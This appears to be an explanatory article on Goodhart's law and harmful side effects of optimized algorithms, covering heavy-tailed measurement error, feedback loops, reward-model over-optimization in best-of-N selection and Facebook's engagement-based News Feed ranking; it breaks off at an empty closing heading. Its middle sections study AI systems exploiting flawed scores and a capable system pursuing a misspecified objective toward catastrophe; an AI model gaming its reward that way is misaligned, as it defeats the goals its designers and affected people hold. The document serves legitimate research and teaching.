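# Harmful side effects of optimized algorithms in complex environments

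## Goals, measures and feedback loops

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer follows, for example to order the posts in a social media feed or pick a driver's route across a city. Companies and public bodies usually tune these procedures to score well on a measure such as clicks, predicted crimes or minutes of travel. The measure stands in for something harder to measure directly, like whether people found the feed worth their time. Once the algorithm is running, people, markets and other programs respond to it, and their responses can make the best-scoring version harmful. Computer scientists study this effect, but economists and social scientists described much of it first, in central banks, schools and factories.

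### Optimizing for a score

Optimizing means searching a set of candidates for the one with the highest score, or the lowest if the score measures something unwanted, such as cost. The set may be small, such as three possible timetables for a bus line. In machine learning, where a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer, the set is enormous. Each candidate is one setting of the program's internal numbers, and there may be billions of these numbers. During training, the computer searches the set by slightly adjusting the numbers in whatever direction improves the score, many thousands of times. Only the score guides this search, so if two candidates score the same, nothing in the procedure favours the one a person would prefer.

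El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give every candidate two scores. The goal, G, is what the designers or the people affected actually want. The measure, M, is the number that the computer can calculate and that the search maximizes or minimizes. The difference between them, M − G, is the discrepancy. A measure is needed because the goal may take too long to compute, be hard to describe in terms a machine can execute, or simply be unknown. Their example is the quality of a scientist. Nobody has a formula for it, so institutions use the "impact" of the scientist's work instead, and since impact is also hard to calculate, they count citations. Even routine machine learning has the same structure, since a designer wants a program that is accurate on future cases but can only score it on a sample of past ones.

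Designers pick a measure because it tracks the goal reasonably well across candidates in general. Optimization selects the candidates with the highest measured scores, and a candidate can score that high either because it is good or because the measure greatly overstates how good it is. Suppose one candidate has a goal score of 70 and a measured score of 75, while another has a goal score of 50 and a measured score of 80. The search returns the second, which is worse. A wider search finds more of both good candidates and overrated ones. Over-optimization means continuing to raise the measure after doing so has stopped helping the goal.

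### Side effects

A side effect is a consequence of using an algorithm that is not counted in the measure the algorithm optimizes. Engineers have always had to deal with side effects one at a time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed them as the first of five research problems, arguing that they are similar across very different tasks and might have a general remedy.

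Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or scrape the walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption in advance. A measure that covers only one aspect of the surroundings gives the others no weight, so the robot will do major damage to them if that yields even a tiny gain on the task. They expected the problem to grow with the complexity of the environment, because the measure would leave out more.

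The paper also argues that side effects are bad on average. People have already arranged their surroundings more or less to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to make things worse than better. This is only a plausible presumption. Some side effects are welcome, and the paper grants that nobody needs to avoid one that everyone likes.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) studied the problem in a set of small simulated environments. Two standard learning algorithms learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but failed where the environment tested for something the reward did not measure. The paper treats these failures as unsurprising, because neither algorithm had any mechanism for avoiding them.

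Cases outside the laboratory tend to be more mundane. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) describes a self-driving car that has been carefully tested to yield to pedestrians and obey traffic rules. The car still drives through puddles at full speed and soaks people on the pavement, because it is designed to minimize travel time. The paper also cites a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. The fault became apparent only after the manufacturer began selling the same machine in Asia, where the homes were different.

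### Counter-productive results

In the puddle example, the passengers get the quick trip they wanted, but other people get splashed. A result is counter-productive when optimization serves the goal itself less well than less optimization would have. The line between a side effect and a counter-productive result depends on whose wishes the goal includes. If the car's goal covers the comfort of everyone on the street, the splash counts against the goal as well. Anyone claiming that an algorithm is counter-productive therefore needs to specify the goal and the comparison, which may be with a milder version of the algorithm or with no algorithm at all.

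Suppose a call centre wants to solve its callers' problems using as little staff time as possible. Its calls last 10 minutes on average and nobody needs to ring twice, so 100 callers take 1,000 minutes. The managers then install software that prompts staff to wrap up, and tune it to reduce average call length. The average falls to 6 minutes, but staff now end many calls before solving the problem, and 80 of every 100 callers must ring once more. The same 100 callers now take 180 calls of 6 minutes each, or 1,080 minutes.

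The measure has improved by 40%, and total work has risen by 8%. The repeat calls are a side effect, since average call length does not count them, and they are also what makes the software counter-productive, since they add to the very work that the managers wanted to reduce. Now add a gentler setting, equally invented, that brings the average down to 8 minutes and causes only 10 repeat calls:

| Setting | Average call | Repeat calls per 100 callers | Total work |
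|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 10 minutes | 0 | 1,000 minutes |
| Gentle | 8 minutes | 10 | 880 minutes |
| Aggressive | 6 minutes | 80 | 1,080 minutes |

The aggressive setting is worse than both the gentle setting and no software. With 50 repeat calls instead of 80, it would have needed 900 minutes, which is still worse than the gentle setting but better than no software. It breaks even with no software at about 67 repeat calls per 100 callers. The centre can't tell from average call length which side of that point it is on, because the average is 6 minutes either way.

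### Feedback loops

Suppose the managers also set the software to press staff harder to keep calls short whenever the queue grows. Repeat calls lengthen the queue, so the software shortens calls further, more problems go unsolved, and more people ring back. This is a feedback loop, in which the algorithm's outputs change its surroundings and therefore its later inputs.

The two basic kinds of feedback loop are reinforcing and balancing. A reinforcing loop amplifies change, as when interest raises the balance of a savings account, which then earns more interest. A balancing loop counteracts change, as when a thermostat turns the heating on in a cold room and off in a warm one. According to *Why Systems Surprise Us*, a textbook chapter on systems thinking, reinforcing loops typically produce exponential growth, while balancing loops typically approach or hold a steady state. Most real systems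 contain both. *Leverage Points*, a summary of ideas from the systems theorist Donella Meadows, gives the example of an epidemic, which grows through a reinforcing loop until a balancing loop curbs its growth or the epidemic destroys itself.

Neither kind of feedback loop is good or bad in itself. In the call centre, a long queue makes some callers hang up and never call back, which shortens the queue. This balancing loop could keep the centre stable for years while many callers get no help.

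A reinforcing feedback loop can also spoil a measure that was sound at first. Amodei and colleagues describe a program that places advertisements and shows the more popular ones in larger type. The designers meant to use clicks to find out which advertisements people consider useful, but larger type itself attracts clicks. An advertisement with a brief burst of early popularity can therefore end up permanently on top, with a click count that mostly reflects how prominently the program has displayed it.

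In fairness research, Pagan and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, classify the loops around automated decisions by the part of the decision process they act on. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists the five types as sampling, individual, feature, outcome and model loops. A lender's decisions, for instance, may change who applies for loans in future (sampling), the applicants' real circumstances (individual), the recorded facts about them (feature), whether they repay (outcome), or the data from which the lender builds its next model (model). Pagan and colleagues found that loops can perpetuate or strengthen a bias, and in some cases reduce it, so the presence of a loop is a reason to look for harm but does not prove that there is any.

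### What a test on stored data leaves out

Developers commonly test an algorithm on records of the past before they release it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the difference between such a test and real use as a pair of formulas. Call the algorithm ω, and let L(x, ω) be the size of its error on a case x. With E standing for an average, the test score and the real performance are

M(ω) = E[−L(x, ω)], with x drawn from the stored test data T

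G(ω) = E[−L(x, ω)], with x drawn from D(ω)

D(ω) is the stream of cases that arises when ω is in use. The formulas differ only in where the cases come from, but ω appears twice in the lower one because it affects both how well the algorithm handles each case and which cases turn up. The stored data T stay the same whichever candidate the developers try, so the test cannot measure the second effect. This effect is not rare; as El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out, people deploy algorithms in order to change something. Even a fixed program that never learns from new data can create the gap between the two formulas by altering its surroundings. When the algorithm makes predictions, researchers call this performative prediction.

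The call centre's managers could have taken last year's calls, cut each by 40%, and estimated 600 minutes per 100 callers. That estimate would leave out the repeat calls that this year's software will cause, because last year's records contain none of them. Some of last year's calls were short, mostly because the problem was easy, and those callers went away satisfied. An analyst who saw that short calls and solved problems go together might wrongly conclude that shorter calls are better.

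A live trial does better. If the managers had run the software on a tenth of their lines and counted who called back, they would have seen the repeat calls within days. But a trial that small barely affects the queue, so it provides little evidence of what happens when every line uses the software and the queue begins to change the settings.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Short calls were a real sign of solved problems until someone tried to exploit the link. The British economist Charles Goodhart generalized this in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia lists the paper as the first to refer to "Goodhart's Law".

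Goodhart's law was originally about monetary policy. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog post that reads as Goodhart's own recollection, describes how central banks in the early 1970s tried to control inflation through the money supply. The money supply can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to target the measure that had tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain part of that, but in most countries the breakdown was worst for the measure that the central bank had chosen to target. The post describes the law as a humorous aside based on "some limited empirical observation", with no deeper analysis. It says the pattern might still be general, because people subject to a target have an incentive to adjust their behaviour to it, and authorities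 that have announced a target have an incentive to show that they met it.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's study of auditing and the growing scrutiny of British universities. Strathern's wording draws on the scholar Keith Hoskin.

Both versions concern how informative the measure is. A measure can stop being informative without the goal getting any worse, so neither version explains when optimization does damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that whether it does depends on how common extreme discrepancies between the measure and the goal are, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that it also depends on how the discrepancy is related to the goal.

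In what is now called Campbell's law, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor." His versions of the idea go back to 1969. Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal, but the examples are good. In Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the children the answers to specific test questions. Soviet factories judged by the weight of their output made the heaviest products they could, such as the largest nails, and those judged by the number of items made the smallest.

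## When a good measure turns harmful

In the simple model of optimization that El-Mhamdi and Hoang use, a measure that is slightly wrong about everything can remain useful under very hard optimization, while one that is nearly always right but occasionally off by a huge amount may not.

### Keeping the top scorers

In the model, each candidate's measured score is its goal score plus a discrepancy, written with the Greek letter ξ (xi):

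M = G + ξ

Candidates vary at random, so the goal and the discrepancy each have an average and a spread. El-Mhamdi and Hoang first assume that the two are independent, so knowing how good a candidate really is doesn't help predict how far off its measured score will be.

Before anyone optimizes, the quality of the measure is its correlation with the goal, ρ, which is 1 for a perfect measure and 0 for a useless one. The noise-to-signal ratio, ε, is the standard deviation of the discrepancy divided by that of the goal. Under independence each follows from the other:

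ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²) and ε = √(1/ρ² − 1)

Optimization then means keeping only the fraction α of candidates with the highest measured scores. Keeping the top half is mild optimization, and keeping one in a million is aggressive. This definition leaves out how a real search works, but it means the same mathematics applies to a hiring committee and a neural network.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang track the average goal score of the survivors, and the correlation between measure and goal among them, as α shrinks. In a weak Goodhart effect, the correlation falls to zero and further selection no longer raises the average goal score. In a strong one, the correlation turns negative and further selection lowers that score.

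### Thin and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part far from the average. Adult heights roughly follow a bell curve, which has a thin tail, so nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. Wealth has a heavy tail, and some people are many thousands of times richer than average. The standard heavy-tailed distribution is the power law, in which the frequency of a value x is proportional to x^−β for a fixed exponent β. The exponential distribution has a heavier tail than the bell curve but a thinner one than the power law.

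Take an employer who tests applicants whose true ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test's discrepancy has a standard deviation of 0.5, which makes its correlation with ability exactly 0.5. To reach a pass mark of 2, an applicant of ability 0.9 needs a discrepancy of at least 1.1, while one of ability 0.4 needs at least 1.6. This table gives the number of times likelier the abler applicant is to pass, with β = 3.5 for the power law:

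| Pass mark | Bell curve | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 134 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 6,700 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

When luck follows a bell curve, each extra bit of it is rarer than the last, so a higher pass mark favours ability more and more. If the goal also follows a bell curve, the average goal value among candidates who pass rises without limit as the pass mark rises. On average, a share ρ² of a candidate's lead over the average score is genuine, where ρ is the correlation between score and goal. For a correlation of 0.9, that share is 81%, however large the lead. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation among candidates who pass falls towards zero, but extremely slowly.

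The exponential distribution is memoryless, so an applicant's chance of having a given amount of additional luck is the same however much they have already needed. Once the pass mark is above 1, raising it therefore does not change the successful applicants' average ability, which stays at about 0.66, compared with 0.5 for all applicants. This is a weak Goodhart effect. A test with a fifth as much luck would bring the average to about 0.90, but raising the pass mark further would not increase it.

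With a power law, the advantage of ability disappears as the pass mark rises, because almost everyone who passes owes it to a freak discrepancy. The employer does best by passing about a quarter of the applicants:

| Pass mark | Share who pass | Their average ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 23% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 2.8% | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.15% | 0.55 |

Among applicants who pass, the correlation between score and ability turns negative because, under a power law, an applicant who needs a larger discrepancy to pass also tends to overshoot the pass mark by more. A power-law discrepancy of at least x exceeds x by x/(β − 2) on average, or two thirds of x when β is 3.5. At a pass mark of 3, applicants of ability 0.9 need a discrepancy of 2.1, and those who pass overshoot by 1.4 on average, for a mean score of 4.4. Applicants of ability 0.4 need 2.6, and those who pass overshoot by 1.73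 on average, for a mean score of 4.73. The weaker applicants who pass therefore tend to score higher. With an exponential discrepancy, both groups overshoot by 0.5 on average, and the scores of those who pass carry no information about ability.

In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis, the correlation can fall as low as −0.5 when the measure is very accurate and β is near 4. It returns towards zero under still harder selection, when ability hardly matters.

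### How far the goal can fall

In the employer's case, hard selection takes average ability from 0.77 back towards 0.5, the average of all applicants. The average can't fall below 0.5 as long as the discrepancy is independent of ability, because greater ability then never makes the test harder to pass. Aggressive use of the test is therefore worse than mild use, and in the limit it is no better than choosing applicants at random.

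The field's vocabulary makes this point easy to miss. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar pair of results for cases where the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is independent of the goal. If the discrepancy is sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average goal value of the selected candidates returns to that of unselected candidates, while if it is thin-tailed, that average can grow without limit. The "catastrophe" in the title is the first result, in which optimization gains nothing.

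Optimizing a measure can push the goal below its unoptimized level only if the discrepancy between the two depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case. Goal scores run from 0 downwards, and very bad candidates are rare. The discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance for every candidate, so the measure looks equally reliable for good and bad ones. But its tail is slightly heavier for worse candidates, with an exponent β of 5 at a goal score of 0, 4.1 at −9, and close to 4 for the very worst. This hardly matters at a modest cut-off, but at an extreme one, most of the selected candidates come from those with the heaviest tails, which are also the worst. As selection tightens, the average goal score of the selected candidates falls without limit.

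An ordinary check of the measure's average error and variance would not reveal the problem. But the construction is artificial and proves only that such a collapse is possible.

### A rule of thumb for when to stop

For discrepancies with thicker tails than a bell curve, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a fraction ε of the candidates. Most people who design measures would be pleased with a correlation of 0.9, but it gives an ε of √(1/0.81 − 1), or about 0.48, so the employer should keep roughly the top half of the applicants (El-Mhamdi and Hoang put it at 49%). A correlation of 0.99 allows the employer to keep only about the top 14%, and picking the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

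The rule would be far too cautious for a bell curve. The measure remains informative among the selected candidates until the fraction kept falls to roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), which is the top 12% for a correlation of 0.9 and one candidate in 50 billion for a correlation of 0.99. Selecting more strictly than that does no harm, because the goal keeps rising.

Even for heavy tails, the rule is only a rough guide. It assumes a fairly accurate measure and has no meaning when ε is above 1, as with the employer's test. It can also be too strict when the goal has a heavy tail. In one example with ε = 1/256, both the goal and the discrepancy follow power laws, and the discrepancy has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the strong Goodhart effect began only when about one candidate in 4 million was selected. If the goal has the heavier tail, the problem vanishes because the top scorers are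 mostly candidates who really are exceptional, and the correlation between the measure and the goal among them approaches 1.

Applying the rule also requires knowing the correlation between the measure and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang concede that nobody can compute this correlation in practice, because the goal is unknown.

### A recommender that misjudges its user

To show how an algorithm's effect on its surroundings can produce such a failure, El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a very simple recommender. Each item of content is a single number, which might stand for the loudness of a song, and the user's taste is a number on the same scale. The user's original preference, θ, is 0.2, and the recommender starts from 0. Each of the 100 rounds has four steps:

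1. The recommender shows an item, x_t.
2. The user's taste shifts towards what the recommender has shown. The current taste is θ_t = (kθ + x_1 + … + x_t)/(k + t), an average of the original preference and all items so far. The number k is the weight of the original preference, so a small k means an easily influenced user.
3. The user asks for a larger number next time if the item was at or below their current taste, and otherwise for a smaller one.
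4. The recommender moves in that direction by ω/t, so its adjustments shrink over time. With ω = 0.3 they are 0.3, 0.15, 0.1 and so on.

The candidate algorithms differ only in the step size ω. Each round adds 1/(0.00001 + (θ_t − x_t)²) to the score, so items closer to the user's current taste add more.

The measure and the goal both use this formula, but for the measure the designers assume a user with a k of 50, while the real user has a k of 5. After ten items at 0, the assumed user's taste would have moved from 0.2 to 0.167, and the real user's to 0.067. So the designers know the user's original taste but badly underestimate how far their recommendations will change it.

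El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 step sizes at random and scored each on the measure and the goal, which had a correlation of 0.8. A step size of 0.19 scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, but scored only 986 on the goal. The best score on the goal was 56,539, from a step size of 0.31, so choosing by the measure achieved less than 2% of the best goal score. Following the rule of thumb would have meant keeping the top 75% of candidates, but this search kept one in 100,000.

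The comparison is with a better-chosen step size, so it doesn't show that the user would be better off with no recommender. The goal also depends only on how well items match the user's current taste, so the drift in taste does not itself count as a harm here.

The scoring formula is another reason for caution. An exact match scores 100,000 in a single round, a miss of 0.01 about 9,000, and a miss of 0.1 about 100. One lucky hit can outweigh everything else, so some of the extreme discrepancies may come from this formula and not from the feedback loop. El-Mhamdi and Hoang think the simulation suggests that nobody can rule out the risk of Goodhart's law applying in practice, but they do not regard it as compelling evidence that it does.

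### From feedback loops to heavy tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's larger claim is that deployment often creates the conditions for a strong Goodhart effect. An algorithm can set off feedback loops, and these might give the difference between test scores and real performance a heavy tail. They cite research on growing networks, financial markets and online sales, where power laws are common. The idea is plausible for reinforcing loops, which turn small early differences into huge ones. Balancing loops tend to shrink differences, so finding a feedback loop is not enough to establish a heavy tail.

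El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this part of their discussion "somewhat speculative" because their main theorems do not apply if the goal and the discrepancy are dependent, as they probably are once an algorithm is in use. They instead argue informally that a test on stored data usually has a limited range, say 0 to 100, while the damage an algorithm can do in the world may have no limit. An algorithm that scores 95 on the test but turns out to be worth −10,000 has a discrepancy of 10,095. On this view, the discrepancy has a heavy tail because possible disasters do, whichever test the developers use.

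The argument has a gap, because choosing by test score makes disasters more likely only if high scores and disasters tend to go together. In the employer's case, large discrepancies are dangerous because they lift weak applicants to the top of the ranking. In the example just given, the large discrepancy gives the disastrous algorithm no advantage, since it scores 95 and a harmless one might too. Whether high scores and disasters tend to go together depends on the particular algorithm and its surroundings, and no general theorem about tails can settle it.

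### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, which El-Mhamdi wrote with Adrien Majka, drops the assumption of independence. It also uses "strong" only for cases where optimization drives the goal to its minimum. By that definition, the employer's power-law case is only weak, because average ability never drops below 0.5.

In the paper's first case, the goal and the discrepancy together follow a two-dimensional bell curve and may be correlated. If the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the average goal of those selected keeps rising as selection tightens, even though the correlation between measure and goal among them falls to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign. The correlation falls because those who pass a very strict cut all have nearly the same measured score, and the tiny differences that remain are a poor guide to who is better.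 The group as a whole is still better than one chosen less strictly, so a vanishing correlation at the top is weak evidence of harm.

They conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are thin. This holds in the case they analyse, where the discrepancy has the same spread for good and bad candidates, but fails when the spreads differ.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study a language model that writes n answers to a question and submits the one that a second program scores highest. They let the scores of right and wrong answers follow two separate bell curves. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, then generating more answers helps at first and later hurts. The two effects balance at roughly

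n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ is the average score, σ the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. Say that right answers score 1 point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, the balance tips at about 3,000 answers. If theirs is 1.5, it tips at about 7. Beyond that point, the single best-scoring answer is increasingly likely to be a wrong one, and as n grows the chance of submitting a right answer falls towards zero. That is worse than submitting one answer at random, and no heavy tail is involved.

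Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *Whether or Where?*. When the discrepancy follows a bell curve whose spread depends on the goal, extreme selection ends up picking candidates at the goal level with the widest spread. If that level is below average, the result is worse than picking at random. In four of the six settings they simulated this way, the goal clearly declined, and in one of those four it had already fallen below the level of random choice.

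Dependence between the goal and the discrepancy can reverse the effect of the tail, so that a lighter tail does more damage. In the second case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, the goal averages 1 and can't go below 0, the discrepancy follows a power law, and large discrepancies occur mostly in candidates with a low goal score. Harder selection then pushes the average goal towards 0, well below its level without optimization. At a high cut-off m, the average goal is about (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible discrepancy and b is the exponent of the power law. A larger b means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and a cut-off of 10, the average goal is about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5. The average is lower for b = 5 because, in this construction, a discrepancy of a given size indicates a worse candidate when the tail is lighter.

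So the thickness of the tail settles the matter only under independence. In general it also matters which candidates the measure overrates.

### Tails in real scoring programs

Some evidence comes from reward models, programs trained to predict how highly people would rate a piece of text. Kwa and colleagues examined two that anyone can download. They used each to score 30,000 strings of random text, and also used one to score 16,000 strings written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked close to a bell curve, which has thin tails, and one was ambiguous. Thin tails in the scores suggest, but do not prove, thin tails in the discrepancy.

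According to the theory that assumes errors are independent of answer quality, such models should be safe to optimize hard. Yet earlier experiments had found that training a language model against a small reward model eventually made its answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are related, so the answers that most exploit the reward model's errors also tend to be bad. They also acknowledge that other reward models may have heavy tails, or that a better search might have found extreme scores in the ones they tested.

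Gui and colleagues tested the theory more directly, by checking whether choosing the best-scoring of many candidates eventually backfires. They ran simulations with a limited range of goal scores and an independent discrepancy. As predicted, the goal kept improving when the discrepancy followed a bell curve, levelled off when it followed a two-sided version of the exponential, and turned down when its tails were clearly heavy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang could study the log-normal discrepancy, a heavy-tailed type, only numerically, and their calculations suggested that the goal falls and then recovers to a new high. Gui and colleagues proved that in this case the goal must eventually return to its average without selection, so any such recovery would be temporary.

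On real questions with checkable answers, Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare and occurred only in coding tasks. This counts against the idea that over-optimization is everywhere, but each question had a pool of only 32 answers. Choosing the best of 32 mostly tests about the top 3% of scores. A fault confined to the top thousandth would rarely show up until someone chose among about a thousand answers, and no test on a limited pool can rule it out.

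Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, they argue that a strong Goodhart effect is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimization. Their first reason is that the discrepancy can grow in every respect that the measure leaves open. This goes further than the mathematics, which they acknowledge covers only specific families of distributions. Their second reason, that nobody can find out the discrepancy's tail in advance because nobody can write down the goal, is sound. But not knowing which tail the discrepancy has is a reason for caution, and doesn't make a heavy tail more likely.

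### Measures that leave something out

A strong Goodhart effect can also arise without any randomness. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value and limited resources to provide them. The measure includes some of these attributes but omits at least one, which creates a constant incentive for an optimizer to take resources from the omitted ones.

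Their example is a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The goal is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the measure. Suppose that no value can fall below zero, and that the recommender starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being:

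| Stage | Revenue + engagement quality (the measure) | Diversity + well-being | Total (the goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Best for the goal | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimization | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest measure | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

Optimization improves the goal until the measure reaches 10. As the measure rises from 10 to 14, the goal loses all of that improvement, and the last small increase in the measure leaves the goal lower than it was before the recommender started. The employer's test did not end up below its starting point in this way.

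Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the pattern holds for any fixed measure that omits a valued attribute, under two conditions. First, changing the world in any direction must eventually become impossible or undesirable, as is typical when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. If it can fall without limit, so can the goal. They also show that people can avoid the loss by revising the measure along the way or keeping the omitted attributes fixed.

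The theorem requires no assumption about tails, but it makes the strong assumption that omitted attributes only use up resources and never help the measured ones. Real platforms lose revenue when unhappy users leave, so a company that maximizes revenue has some reason to protect well-being. That reason weakens when users have nowhere else to go, or when the harm falls on people who aren't users. The theorem also concerns optimization that continues indefinitely, and in the table a designer who stopped early would have been better off.

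Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend this line of work to highly capable AI. Their baseline is a system that knows nothing about its surroundings or its designers' wishes, such as a robot with an untrained control program, which would just fall over. Under their conditions, a very capable system that maximizes a fixed score for outcomes does far worse than this baseline, unless the score contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designers want. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces something valuable. The result assumes that nearly all possible outcomes are close to worthless by human standards, so a powerful search for slightly the wrong thing will almost certainly end in one of them.

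## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

In January 2018, Facebook began ranking posts in its News Feed to maximize a new metric called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). The News Feed is the personalized scroll of posts, photos and links where users spend most of their time on the platform. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the change would strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being, but Facebook's own researchers later warned that it was making the platform an angrier place.

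Platforms need a number to rank posts by because there are far too many posts to show everyone. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, about 42 million people use Twitter (now X) each day and create some 400 million posts, of which each person reads a few hundred. "Keep users entertained" is too vague an instruction for choosing among them, so platforms predict engagement (clicks, replies, shares, viewing time and similar reactions) and rank posts largely by that prediction.

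### Facebook's point system

Hagey and Horwitz used internal documents to reconstruct the history of the change in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (The Wall Street Journal, 2021). Zuckerberg publicly cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with others, and predicted that the change would reduce the time users spent on Facebook.

The documents also show a business motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and for years people had been writing fewer original posts about their own lives. Staff feared users might eventually leave. Facebook's teams never fully worked out the cause of the decline, but they suspected professionally made video was crowding out posts by friends.

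Facebook scored the interactions that a post attracted as follows:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without added text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The goal was closer relationships and greater well-being, which the points were used to measure. A long comment from a friend is probably a better sign of a relationship than a like, but a long insult received the same points as a long, friendly comment from the same person.

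Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about this in the autumn of 2018. A BuzzFeed list of things that white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone were worth as much as 480,000 likes before multipliers. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals had trouble getting noticed. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform." He had a commercial reason to object, since BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, but Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously and cited it in a memo.

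### How publishers and parties adapted

Publishers and political parties could see which of their posts spread, and they made more like them. This gave the algorithm more divisive material to choose from, and the success of that material encouraged others to copy it.

In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported complaints from political parties about the company's new algorithm. The social media team of one unnamed Polish party estimated that the algorithm had shifted its posts from half positive and half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but that "you use what works." Parties in Taiwan and India had similar complaints, and some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

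These are the parties' own accounts, and no controlled comparison supports them. A party that wants to go negative anyway may find it convenient to blame an algorithm. But the parties were describing their own conduct in unflattering terms, and teams in several countries gave much the same account. Figures on the tone of debate are harder to interpret. A security firm found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% in 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have raised tempers however Facebook ranked posts.

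The change brought some of the results Facebook wanted. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Tests in August 2018 showed that the decline in comments had slowed and that the number of daily users had mostly improved. Posts from people close to a user were also more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

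The new ranking served Facebook's business better than the old one but may have been worse for users. Hagey and Horwitz report no direct measurement of relationships or well-being, so it is less certain whether the ranking was counterproductive for either.

### The fixes that staff proposed

Facebook's researchers traced much of the problem to reshared posts, which were unusually likely to contain misinformation and violent content. One part of the algorithm, "downstream MSI", raised a post in a user's feed if the system predicted that people further along the chain of reshares, who might be strangers to the user, would comment on it or share it.

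Early tests showed that weakening this component for posts about civic matters and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her notes of the meeting, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." By then, Facebook was protecting MSI for its own sake, even when the researchers' evidence suggested that it was rewarding the wrong posts.

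In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that the company has a team to track down such exploits. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that a ranking change did not cause the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but Facebook's researchers had made the narrower claim that the ranking rewarded divisive posts and that publishers and political parties had responded. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* uses the history of Facebook's metrics to show how little control engineers have over such feedback loops.

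### What users engage with and what they say they want

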